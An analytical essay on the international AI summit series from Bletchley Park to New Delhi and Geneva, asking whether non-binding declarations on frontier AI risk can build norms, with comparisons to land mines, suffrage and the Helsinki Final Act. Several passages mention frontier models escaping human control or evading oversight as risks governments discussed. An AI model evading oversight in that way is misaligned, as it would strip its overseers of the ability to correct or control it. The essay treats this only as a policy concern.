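# AI summits without binding outcomes: whether talking about frontier risk has value

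## The summits, what they agreed and the two arguments about them

AI summits are international meetings at which heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The British government started the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three meetings, and Switzerland will host a fifth in June 2027. Governments have signed declarations at the end of each summit so far, and AI companies have made public pledges alongside them, but none of these texts is binding under international law. People who follow the summits disagree about their value, and most sharply about the value of discussing severe harm from the most capable AI systems.

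Officials and researchers call those systems frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines them as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the best models of the time. That threshold rises as the technology improves, so a model at the frontier in November 2023 is far below it today. Frontier risk is the severe harm that such models could cause, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, by carrying out large cyberattacks or by escaping human control. It is much narrower than "AI risk", which also includes biased hiring software, deepfakes and lost jobs.

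### Four summits

About 150 people came to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. Governments made more specific promises on the second day. They backed a report on the state of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. A smaller group agreed with the leading companies that state bodies would test the next generation of models before release. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, the first government body set up to test advanced models and study their risks.

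The Seoul summit followed on 21 and 22 May 2024, with South Korea and Britain as co-chairs. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent to link their safety institutes in a network. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement promising to work on thresholds for severe risk. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the ministers' statement, according to the consultancy Access Partnership. Brazil and Ireland, which were both at Bletchley, are also not among the signatories. AI companies made voluntary pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The main pledge was that each company would publish, before the next summit, a safety framework setting out which risks it tests for, which levels of risk it will not accept and what it does when a model reaches them.

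France broadened the agenda at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, which drew participants from over 100 countries. The summit statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), deals mainly with access, jobs, energy and "public interest" AI. The summit's concrete products were a platform to support public interest projects and an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, for AI's energy use. The signatories said little about frontier risk beyond praising the two earlier summits and noting the voluntary commitments companies had made there. China signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The Canadian list contains 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Two days after the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI*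 (2025) put the number of countries at 61, so a few may have joined late.

The AI Impact Summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. India admitted some 300,000 people, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) described the result as more of a trade show than a policy conference. More than 20 heads of state attended, as did the chief executives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The declaration is about spreading the benefits of AI and contains the word "voluntary" ten times. The US signed this one, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy,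 called these promises a retreat from the Seoul pledges.

Press reports give the number of endorsers in New Delhi as 88, 91 or 92, and each figure was correct at the time. On 21 February, India's technology minister announced 88 endorsers, of which 86 were countries and two were international organisations (Deccan Chronicle, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). The figure to use is 92, from the full list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), which names 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

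| Summit | Signatories of the widest text | US | UK | China | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | To let state bodies test their next models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | No | To publish safety frameworks before Paris |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | To join a coalition on sustainable AI |
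| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, EU, one UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | To share usage data and test in more languages |

The two countries that matter most for frontier AI have signed the same summit statement only twice. The first statement acknowledged a possible catastrophe, and the second did not mention frontier AI.

### Geneva, and a separate track at the United Nations

Switzerland will hold the next summit at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists the organisers' two priorities, prosperity from AI and its safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, as Swissinfo reported.

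It is easy to confuse this with the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 in the same Geneva conference centre. The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue, and all 193 member states have a seat, whereas a summit's host decides whom to invite. The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, counted 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A 40-member scientific panel presented its first report there and made no policy recommendations, saying they would politicise its evidence.

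Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, reported on over 1,500 written submissions made before the Dialogue's first session. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power and skills) first, while most other groups put safety first. Of the experts Tanner, Kerry and colleagues convened after the session, several thought it had given poorer countries their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found the talk abstract. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit, and the General Assembly has so far given the Dialogue no mandate beyond that session.

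### Binding, precise and enforced

Much of the argument over the summits confuses three properties of a promise. One sentence in the ministers' statement from Seoul is enough to distinguish them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the statement with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In it, the signatories "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

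The promise ministers made in Seoul is not legally binding. It sets out plans and ambitions, not legal duties, so a minister who went home and did nothing broke no law.

It is precise if an outsider can tell whether the government kept it. Here the sentence does somewhat better. There is a deadline, and there is a product, namely proposals. But no particular government has to write them and no government has to adopt them, so a single thin paper handed round before February 2025 would have been enough. (The Paris statement contains no thresholds.)

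And it is enforced if somebody imposes a cost on a government that breaks it. The Seoul text gives nobody that job.

A promise can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the ministers had put the same words into a treaty and replaced "plan to" with "shall". The promise would then be binding, but it would be no more precise, and still nobody would enforce it. Or suppose each government had announced, outside any treaty, that by 10 February 2025 it would publish the test result at which it would ask a company to hold back a model. That promise would not be legally binding, but any journalist could check on 11 February whether the government had kept it, and a government that missed the date would have to explain why. So breaking a non-binding promise can damage a government politically, and how much depends a good deal on how precise the promise was. A treaty duty to "take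 appropriate measures", on the other hand, is binding, but it is almost impossible to show that anyone has broken it.

### The argument for meeting anyway

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest defence of the series. Thirty researchers from universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind wrote the policy memo shortly before the Paris summit. They accept that the summits are "primarily discussion-based" but think the discussion works anyway.

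They argue that without the summits, heads of government would have had no regular occasion to discuss the most capable AI systems, because no other forum was devoted to them. In their view, the meetings made leaders aware of how fast the technology was moving and led some countries to give AI governance a higher priority. Scheduling the next summit in advance also put some of the pressure on companies that a legal duty would have, since those that promised safety frameworks in Seoul knew they would face the same governments again in Paris. High-level attention gave safety teams more influence inside the companies. Officials elsewhere could also build on the results, as the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI did.

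Most of this depends on two ideas, norms and institutional memory. A norm is a shared expectation about how a certain kind of actor should behave, such as that a company should test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A norm can exist without a treaty, and a company that ignores one can lose customers, staff or political goodwill. Institutional memory is the knowledge, records and working relations that survive a change of host, staff or government. The officials who prepare a summit will move on to other posts, but a test method, a file of past results or a habit of telephoning the institute in another capital can outlast them. The memo proposes a small core team to preserve this memory from one summit to the next.

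The strongest form of the argument for the summits is that talks have to come before binding agreements, because governments will not bind themselves over a danger that they have not recognised, cannot measure and have never discussed with their rivals. On this view, it is unfair to judge the early meetings by the absence of a treaty.

This account calls for some caution, because organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo, and Bengio, who co-wrote it, leads the scientific report that it lists among the achievements. The memo also credits the series with an "ability to secure concrete commitments", which judges the summits by more immediate results than the argument from sequence requires. If commitments were proof of success in 2024, their decline in Paris and New Delhi should count as evidence against it.

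### The argument that talk without commitments is failure

Gerhard Andrey, a member of the Swiss parliament, argued the opposing view in a column about the coming Geneva summit, *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* ("The Geneva AI summit must bring results"). Andrey (2026) wrote that some summits end with a group photograph and few change the course of events. Andrey thinks Geneva has to be one of the few because AI systems are growing more powerful within weeks and months.

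*Do AI summits work?* (2026), a comment that the London think tank Chatham House published during the New Delhi summit, develops this argument further. It describes the summits' whole record as "limited, non-binding, principles-based efforts" that look smaller each year compared with the speed of the technology. It argues that as more countries, companies and causes joined, safety had to compete with promises to spread AI faster, and the meetings had too many agendas to settle anything. It recommends smaller gatherings of experts or neighbouring states, which can work out solutions that larger meetings adopt later.

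Chatham House's criticism of the summits is qualified. It grants that each one made a little progress, and it approvingly cites the view that an imperfect summit is better than none. Concluding from this that a summit without concrete commitments has failed takes two further steps, both plausible.

One step is about incentives. Companies and states that are racing each other will keep an unenforceable promise only while it requires little sacrifice, and frontier risk matters most when keeping it would require a great deal. A long list of signatories may just show that the text doesn't require anyone to do anything. The other step is about time. In New Delhi, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that AI matching the full range of human abilities could arrive within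 five. If Altman is right, there may be only one or two more summits before then, and a process that lays foundations for a decade would be of little use.

Both sides can cite the US decision to sign in New Delhi after refusing in Paris. Brookings took it as a possible indication that Washington was open to voluntary cooperation. A critic would answer that Washington signed because the text no longer contained anything it would object to.

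Bletchley failed to produce anything "concrete" if the word means "binding", but not necessarily if it means "precise enough to check", because governments there promised a scientific report and Bengio's group has delivered it more than once. The summit can also be judged by a standard that came from its participants. According to the UK government's summary, several of them suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course". By that standard, the early pledges were a first step, and it is fair to ask whether legal requirements have followed.

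### What each side would have to show

"Summits are useful" is too vague to test. The defenders' argument contains at least six separate claims about cause and effect, and some could be true while others are false.

The attention argument is that the summits caused governments to take up frontier risk. An obvious alternative explanation is that officials became worried by watching the models improve. The argument would be stronger if governments that attended took up the subject earlier than similar governments that did not, or if officials traced particular decisions to a particular meeting. If attention rises and falls with new models and accidents, regardless of the meetings, the summits deserve little credit.

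Mentioning a risk is easy and does not by itself create a norm. A norm exists when actors feel they must follow it or explain why they have not. The summits' defenders need cases of socialisation, in which a state or company came to accept an expectation through contact with others who already held it, and kept to it even when that was against its interests. A concern that drops out of the summit text when a new host takes over, and that nobody protests losing, looks more like the previous host's preference than a norm.

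Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds no one. Cheap talk can still change how rivals behave when both want to avoid the same accident and only need to know what the other will do, but it should change little when each gains by getting ahead. Useful evidence would be a case in which the US or China, or one of two competing companies, acted differently because of something it learned from the other at a meeting, not just a friendly communiqué.

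Pledges are the easiest summit outcome to check, because a company either published a safety framework or did not. But publication alone proves less than it seems to, because some companies had safety policies before Seoul. Seven published theirs in the week before Bletchley, which suggests that the summit set a deadline but leaves open how much it changed. A company delaying or restricting a model because of its pledge would be strong evidence that the summits had value. Missing frameworks, or promises that companies quietly rewrite when they start to constrain them, would be evidence against it.

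Voluntary pledges may serve as a first draft of legislation. Evidence for this would be statutes that borrow the pledges' terms, or legislators who cite them. A law that resulted from a separate domestic campaign, or that parliament was already writing before the summit, would not support the claim even if it covers the same issues.

The claim that summits build institutional memory can be tested when a government or summit host changes. It holds if staff, test methods and contacts between safety institutes survive the change and someone uses them later. Reports that nobody consults don't support the claim, and neither does an institute that keeps its budget but stops studying severe risk.

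Critics who say that the summits do harm, and not merely that they achieve little, also have a causal claim to defend. They have to show that the talks displaced some stronger action. A minister citing voluntary pledges as the reason for shelving a bill would be good evidence, as would a company lobbying with the same argument. If the governments that host and attend the summits are also the ones that legislate, or if no stronger measure had a chance of passing anyway, the summits displaced nothing, however weak their declarations were.

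## How repeated discussion can turn a concern into a norm

The claim that summits build norms rests on a theory from international relations. Its best-known version is in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by Finnemore and Sikkink (1998). They looked mainly at norms that had spread, such as votes for women, the protection of medics in war and the ban on land mines, and concluded that such norms go through a three-stage "life cycle".

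### The life cycle of a norm

A norm begins with a few people who want others to behave differently. Finnemore and Sikkink call them norm entrepreneurs. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. Armies at the time treated captured doctors as spoils of war, so Dunant's group had to convince commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to give them access to ministers and the press.

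If a norm's advocates win over enough governments, it reaches a tipping point. This rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and which states adopt it also matters. A state is "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to banning them, but France and Britain were, because they produced them. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban, roughly a third of the total. France and Britain joined them in the middle of the year, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 states supporting the treaty by December.

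After the tipping point, governments adopt a norm for different reasons. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and 1930, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, some without such pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink think governments at this stage want to look legitimate, fit in and have others think well of them. Eventually people stop discussing the norm, as they have with whether medics deserve protection in war.

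Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in how governments justify breaking it. In the 1990s, the United States kept land mines in South Korea but felt obliged to explain why it needed them there. That explanation was evidence of a norm against land mines, even though the United States was breaking it.

Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third figure as a tentative hypothesis and illustrate it with suffrage and land mines. They concede that nobody has explained why norms reach a tipping point or can predict when one will. To adopt these norms, a country had to change its election law or publicly support banning a weapon, either of which demands considerably more than signing a declaration.

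### Changing minds

The life cycle describes how norms spread, but governments can respond to talk in several ways, and each leaves different evidence. The most ambitious is persuasion, in which a listener changes their belief because of an argument they were free to reject. The German political scientist Thomas Risse calls this arguing, as opposed to bargaining or debating to win, because the participants are prepared to give way to a better argument themselves.

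Checkel's *Persuasion in International Institutions* examines whether members of two expert committees persuaded each other. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, set up both committees in the early 1990s. The committee on national minorities sat for five years, but its members hardly tried to persuade each other. The war in Bosnia had made their subject highly contentious, so they traded concessions from fixed positions. The committee on nationality did duller work, much of it on immigration procedures, and attracted less political attention. In a small working group, its members talked freely about what nationality meant in modern Europe, and at least two of them appear to have changed their views fundamentally.

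From this and similar cases, Checkel concludes that persuasion works best in small, private meetings, on subjects that are not yet political, and with people who are new to the subject. Ukraine in the 1990s had many such people because the Soviet Union had made the important decisions in Moscow, leaving the new state with few officials who had settled views on citizenship. The head of the citizenship department in the president's office was an academic who had studied constitutional law and local government.

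Persuasion is hard to observe. Checkel interviewed committee members in five rounds over five years, asked them whether coercion, bargaining, persuasion or imitation best described their meetings, and checked the answers against confidential summaries. The best evidence of persuasion would be a belief that outlasts the incentives for holding it. According to *The false promise of the better argument*, genuine persuasion is "neither observable nor knowable", so scholars end up crediting whichever arguments they themselves think good. That warning is fair, but the same objection would apply to a government's fears and interests, which nobody can observe directly either and which political scientists routinely infer from indirect evidence.

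The big sessions of an AI summit are close to the worst setting for persuasion. Even the Bletchley Park summit was large for this purpose, and New Delhi was vastly larger. The meetings of officials who draft the texts, and the expert group that writes Bengio's scientific report, are much more promising. In 2023 few ministers had held a view on frontier AI for long, so many of them were novices in Checkel's sense. By 2026 their governments had positions and investments to defend, so any large-scale persuasion probably happened early.

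### Wanting to belong

Social pressure requires a group whose approval a government wants and some shared idea of how members of that group behave. It changes what the government does, sometimes without changing its beliefs. For this reason, Johnston (2001) distinguishes it from persuasion in *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments*.

In *Social States*, Johnston later tested both processes, along with simple imitation, on China's part in international security bodies between 1980 and 2000. China was a hard case. *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, Olson's (2012) review of the book, explains that the country had inherited a power-politics outlook from the Mao era, yet it cooperated on matters that affected its relative security, such as the treaty banning nuclear tests. Other states sometimes offered China something in return, but Johnston argues that material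 incentives are not enough to explain its conduct. The evidence comes largely from anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials between 1996 and 2001, so it is difficult for others to check. China's cooperation also had limits, as it refused to sign the land mines treaty even after most of the world had accepted it.

Campaigners can also apply the pressure by shaming a government until holding out would hurt it more than giving in. Checkel (2001), in *Why Comply?*, calls this "social sanctioning". Checkel compared how Germany and Ukraine responded to new European norms on citizenship, and found that weighing gains and losses explained more in Germany, with its many competing institutions and long history on the subject, while learning explained more in Ukraine.

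If social pressure is at work, a government should give way when it would otherwise stand alone, and return to its old habits when others stop watching or another government joins it in refusing. The rush of company safety policies just before the Bletchley summit may fit this pattern. The Paris summit is less encouraging for the summits' defenders, because the United States and Britain both refused to sign, and the United States was still invited to the next summit.

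### Being held to one's own words

In the early 1990s most members of the European Community were in no hurry to admit the former communist countries. Schimmelfennig, in *The Community Trap*, classes nine of the fifteen states that belonged by 1995 as "brakemen", and several had solid reasons. Poorer members stood to lose farm and regional subsidies, and estimates of the necessary budget increase ran from 20 per cent to two-thirds. The candidates had no leverage over the members. Most did 40 to 65 per cent of their trade with the EU, while the whole region accounted for no more than 5 per cent of the average member's external trade. Yet in March 1998 the EU opened the accession process with ten of the candidates.

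Schimmelfennig explains this as rhetorical entrapment. For decades the member states had justified European integration as a community of all the continent's liberal democracies, and they had written that idea into their treaties. The candidate countries and their supporters quoted it back to them. A government that opposed enlargement in principle would have looked hypocritical to its peers, so the opponents stopped objecting in principle and fought over the terms instead.

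Entrapment requires an earlier public commitment, a standard clear enough to quote, someone to quote it, and a speaker who cares about their reputation in the group. Opponents who lose the argument keep their interests and opinions but stop voicing them, so a researcher has to look for arguments they used to make and no longer dare to. Schimmelfennig admits that this does not directly prove that worries about credibility caused the decision.

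A government in this position can still play the norm down, reinterpret it, deny that it applies, or appeal to a competing value that the group also holds. More recent work on EU and NATO enlargement since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine supports a more modest version of the theory. *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* finds that the theory still holds up well, but that its limits need to be specified more carefully now that populist and non-liberal forces compete with the old consensus. The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse* describes a trap that strengthens the commitment of politicians who already favour enlargement but "does not convert sceptics".

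Scholars disagree about whether entrapment turns into belief. In their work on human rights, Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink suggest that politicians who keep talking about rights in public eventually come to accept them. Checkel doubts it, because nobody has shown how a person gets from using an argument tactically to believing it. The summits' defenders have reason to hope he is wrong, because a government's purely tactical commitment should last only as long as somebody keeps quoting it, and a new host with other priorities could stop holding governments to what they said.

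### What Bletchley supplied

The British government was the chief norm entrepreneur in 2023, and the summit was its platform. Researchers such as Bengio had made the case in public earlier that year, as had the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who in May signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Unusually, some of the people the norm would restrain were among its first advocates, whereas Dunant had to win over the generals. The executives' support made the concern respectable very quickly, but it also gave their companies a say in what the norm would require.

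The summit gave officials agreed language for discussing the risk. Before November 2023, a civil servant who wanted to raise the possibility of an AI catastrophe could cite scientists and open letters. Afterwards, they could also cite the declaration's warning, which their own government had approved. The declaration placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier models and named safety testing as one way to meet it. The term "frontier AI" helped too, because it separated these systems from the many other things that ministries call AI. Finnemore and Sikkink regard naming a problem as a large part of a norm entrepreneur's work.

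China's signature mattered because China is a critical state in their sense. If Chinese developers ignore a norm, it cannot prevent a Chinese model from causing a disaster, and American companies have a reason to ignore it too. China's signature also made it harder to dismiss frontier risk as a purely Western worry.

It is much less clear why China signed. Its officials may have been persuaded, or they may not have wanted to be the only ones to refuse. Or the text may have required so little that they had no reason to object. China did not sign in Seoul six months later, when the text was about thresholds, which gives the third explanation some support, although one abstention isn't enough to settle the matter.

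The governments at Bletchley agreed that a risk exists and that developers bear particular responsibility for it, but not on what anyone must do. Finnemore and Sikkink borrow the political scientist James Fearon's general form for a social norm, "good people do X in situations A, B and C". In the declaration, the good people are responsible developers and X is roughly testing, but the situations are barely defined. It does not specify which test result should stop a release, or what a government should do if the company releases the model anyway. The land mines campaign had a much easier rule to pass on, because anybody can tell whether an army is laying mines.

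The number of signatories does not show that a norm on frontier AI has taken hold. The 28 countries at Bletchley are about 15 per cent of the UN's members, less than half of the one-third threshold. The 90 that endorsed the New Delhi declaration are 47 per cent, but that text does not mention frontier AI, so endorsing it does not count as adopting a norm about it. A third of all states may be the wrong measure for a technology that only a handful of countries can build, and the US and China are arguably most of the relevant population. If so, whether a norm forms depends mainly on those two governments, and has little to do with peer pressure or a cascade among the other 191.

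The excuses governments give are mixed evidence of a norm. When Britain refused to sign in Paris, a government spokesperson said the text did not deal sufficiently with national security, which suggests that Britain still thought a summit statement ought to cover severe risks. Kratsios offered no excuse in New Delhi for rejecting global governance of AI. His silence is consistent with a government that does not recognise a norm or wants to get rid of one, though a government can reject global governance and still accept safety tests.

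### Helsinki, 1975

The Helsinki Final Act is the best precedent for defenders of non-binding texts. The Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and nearly all the states of Europe signed it in August 1975, after a long conference on European security, and deliberately did not make it a treaty. The Soviet Union mainly wanted recognition of Europe's postwar borders, and in exchange it accepted a principle on human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The act also contained a principle forbidding interference in a state's internal affairs, and many observers expected this to take precedence whenever the two conflicted.

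People in the Soviet bloc started quoting the human-rights clauses of the Helsinki Final Act within a year of its signing. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected reports of violations and sent them to the governments that had signed. In January 1977 the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77 cited the Final Act alongside two UN human-rights covenants. Western governments raised cases like these at the review meetings held in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna between 1977 and 1989.

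Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that these norms "contributed directly to the demise of communism" in the Eastern bloc. In his account, the Final Act changed the East-West agenda and gave scattered opposition groups a common platform. This is mostly entrapment in the sense used above. The Politburo had signed a text that its own citizens could cite to foreign governments, so nobody had to convert its members to liberalism.

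There are other strong explanations for the collapse. The Soviet economy had been stagnating for years under a heavy military burden. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, chose not to send troops when the governments of Eastern Europe began to fall, unlike his predecessors in 1956 and 1968. Solidarity, the trade union that became Poland's mass opposition, grew out of strikes and had the support of the Catholic Church. The Final Act also did little to protect the people who relied on it. The authorities arrested Orlov in 1977, and by 1982 they had jailed or exiled so many members of the Moscow group that it disbanded. Poland's rulers imposed martial law in December 1981 despite having signed the Final Act.

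Romania and Bulgaria are evidence against the strongest version of Thomas's argument. Both countries had only small Helsinki movements, yet their regimes fell within weeks of the others in late 1989, so the Final Act can't have been necessary everywhere. The argument holds up well in a weaker form, in which the Act obliged governments to answer questions about how they treated their citizens and helped opposition groups organise and find allies abroad. That is a considerable effect for a document with no legal force, though it took more than a decade and very probably depended on Gorbachev.

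The AI summits share some of the conditions that made this possible and lack others.

| Condition | Helsinki | AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| Words that outsiders can quote against a signatory | Named freedoms that governments promised to respect | A responsibility for developers, but few duties for governments |
| People at home with a reason to quote them | Dissidents, religious minorities, would-be emigrants | Campaigners, researchers and company staff, who have far less freedom in China |
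| Meetings that go back over old promises | Regular reviews of how states had applied the Final Act | A next summit, for which the host chooses a new theme |
| Foreign governments willing to press the point | The US and several of its allies | Britain in 2023 and 2024, with no consistent successor |
| Something to lose by walking away | Recognition of the post-war borders | Nothing comparable |

The last row may matter most. Helsinki was a trade, so the Soviet leadership could not easily disown the clauses it disliked without endangering the ones it had wanted. Governments at the AI summits gave up nothing and gained little beyond being seen to take part, so they lost almost nothing by dropping the subject of frontier risk.

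Organisers could copy the review meetings more easily than the other conditions. Each agenda could include a standing item under which every signatory reported what it had done about the previous summit's text. This would need no treaty, and it would make it harder for a host to change the subject, because each summit would have to return to the earlier text. Without such an item, Paris and New Delhi took the way out that Schimmelfennig describes by bringing in competing values, such as access, jobs and development, which are good values that nobody could oppose.

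Campaigners in democracies have an advantage over Orlov, since they can quote a declaration to a minister without going to prison. But they speak for people whom frontier AI may harm in the future, so they can't name a victim the way the dissidents of the 1970s could name a prisoner.

### The norms that failed

One objection is that scholars know about suffrage and land mines because those campaigns succeeded. If they study only successful campaigns, they will find norm entrepreneurs, conferences and declarations in nearly all of them, and may conclude that conferences and declarations work.

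A researcher who studies only the concerns that became norms cannot tell whether international conferences helped. Suppose that campaigners raise 100 concerns and ten become norms. Nine of those ten had a conference, which looks impressive, but so did 81 of the 90 that failed. Nine of the 90 concerns with a conference therefore succeeded, as did one of the ten without. The success rate is 10 per cent either way, so the conferences made no difference.

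Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point. They cite the temperance movement, which campaigned against alcohol. It was powerful, and many of its leaders had also campaigned for women's suffrage and against slavery, but it never achieved a similar international norm. Checkel also acknowledges that too many scholars of persuasion, Checkel included, had tested complicated explanations on a handful of cases.

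There is also a bias in the other direction, because political scientists tend to ignore the most successful norms, which people no longer notice. This makes it even harder to say how often talk works. Nobody has a list of every concern that governments have discussed, so we cannot use the theory to estimate a success rate for the AI summits.

It is better at explaining why one attempt succeeds and another fails, if researchers include both. The two committees in Strasbourg and China's refusal over land mines are useful evidence for this reason. *How Ideas Spread* compares how two international norms fared in ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, and finds that acceptance depended on whether local advocates could rework the norm to fit existing beliefs. Something similar may have happened when India rebuilt the summit around development. But a reworked norm has to keep some of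 its original content, so a declaration that leaves out frontier AI replaces the original concern rather than reworking it.

Finnemore and Sikkink report a hypothesis that norms spread most easily when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to injury is short. They add that a new norm benefits from resembling an old one, as the ban on chemical weapons benefited from an older prohibition on poison. This suggests that norms will form sooner for some frontier AI risks than for others. An expectation that companies stop their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon would protect identifiable victims and could build on an existing treaty ban on such weapons. Loss of human control involves a longer and more disputed chain of events and has no close precedent in law, so governments will probably be slower to agree on what a responsible developer must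 do about it.

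## How far governments now discuss frontier risk, and what caused it

A concern can become a norm only if governments keep raising it. In 2026 presidents and foreign ministers repeatedly raised frontier risk, but mostly outside the summit series, whose declarations by then contained little or nothing about it. This weakens the claim that the summits made severe AI risk a normal topic for governments.

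### The wording of the declarations

In the Bletchley declaration, governments named "unintended issues of control" as a possible cause of catastrophe, but did not try to define how much risk would be too much.

The ministers who met in Seoul six months later were more specific. They worried about models that could "evade human oversight" or help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They also planned to identify risk thresholds, the first attempt in the summit series to define what level of risk is too high.

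On frontier risk, governments in Paris did little more than "note the voluntary commitments" that companies had already made. They promised instead to keep working on the risk to "information integrity", which roughly means disinformation. The New Delhi declaration does not mention frontier AI. IAPS found that the declaration's language was mostly aspirational and came from past UN resolutions, which helps explain how 90 countries could endorse it.

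| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Severe risks, with examples | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control" | Models that "evade human oversight" | Absent | Absent |
| Thresholds | Absent | A plan to identify them before Paris | Absent | Absent |
| Testing of frontier models | A responsibility of developers | A task for developers and a network of state institutes | Only a reference to companies' earlier pledges | Absent |

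The language on frontier risk grew stronger between Bletchley and Seoul, then almost vanished within nine months. In those months France took over as host, Donald Trump returned to the White House and the number of signatories doubled. A text that every government must accept tends to include only what the most reluctant one will sign, so the longer list of signatories probably mattered. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the United States and China both agreed to the Bletchley text, which was frank about catastrophe.

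A summit declaration mostly reflects what the host wanted to discuss and what the guests would accept, so it is a poor guide to any one government's views. The UN's records from 2026 are a better guide.

### AI at the General Assembly

Every September, leaders address the UN General Assembly in a "general debate" on subjects of their choice. In 2026, 194 delegations spoke, including non-member observers. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, counted 128 that mentioned AI, up from five in 2022 (Shang, 2026, *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕* ["General debate of the 81st UN General Assembly closes"]). More delegations mentioned AI than climate change or human rights.

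In November Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). His figures are consistent with Rahman's. The starting figures differ because Rahman used 2022, when five leaders mentioned AI. The 2026 figures, 128 and 135, probably differ because Rahman counted only the general debate, while Gill referred to the Assembly's whole high-level week, though this is unconfirmed. That week includes special meetings on subjects such as climate and pandemics, where a few more leaders could have mentioned AI.

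Either way, the increase is very large, and neither pair of figures does much to explain it. The 2022 debate was two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and over a year before Bletchley, so the rise from five to 128 spans the arrival of chatbots, four AI summits and an alarming summer in 2026. Comparing two years can't show how much each contributed, but yearly counts might. For example, a large jump in September 2023 would be evidence against crediting the summits, because the first was held two months later.

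A speech that mentions AI may not discuss frontier risk. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that Trump mentioned AI to denounce the idea of a "globalist scheme" for controlling it. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned that AI might soon make decisions on the battlefield. A simple count of speeches that mention AI gives all three the same weight as one about losing control of a frontier model.

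How often a word comes up in debate does not show what governments will do about the subject. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reports that the word that "rose above all others" in the 2026 debate was "peace", which is not a sign that wars are ending.

### The Security Council's meeting

The Security Council discussed frontier risk more closely in the same week. On 23 September France, which held the Council's presidency, convened a meeting on AI and international security. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

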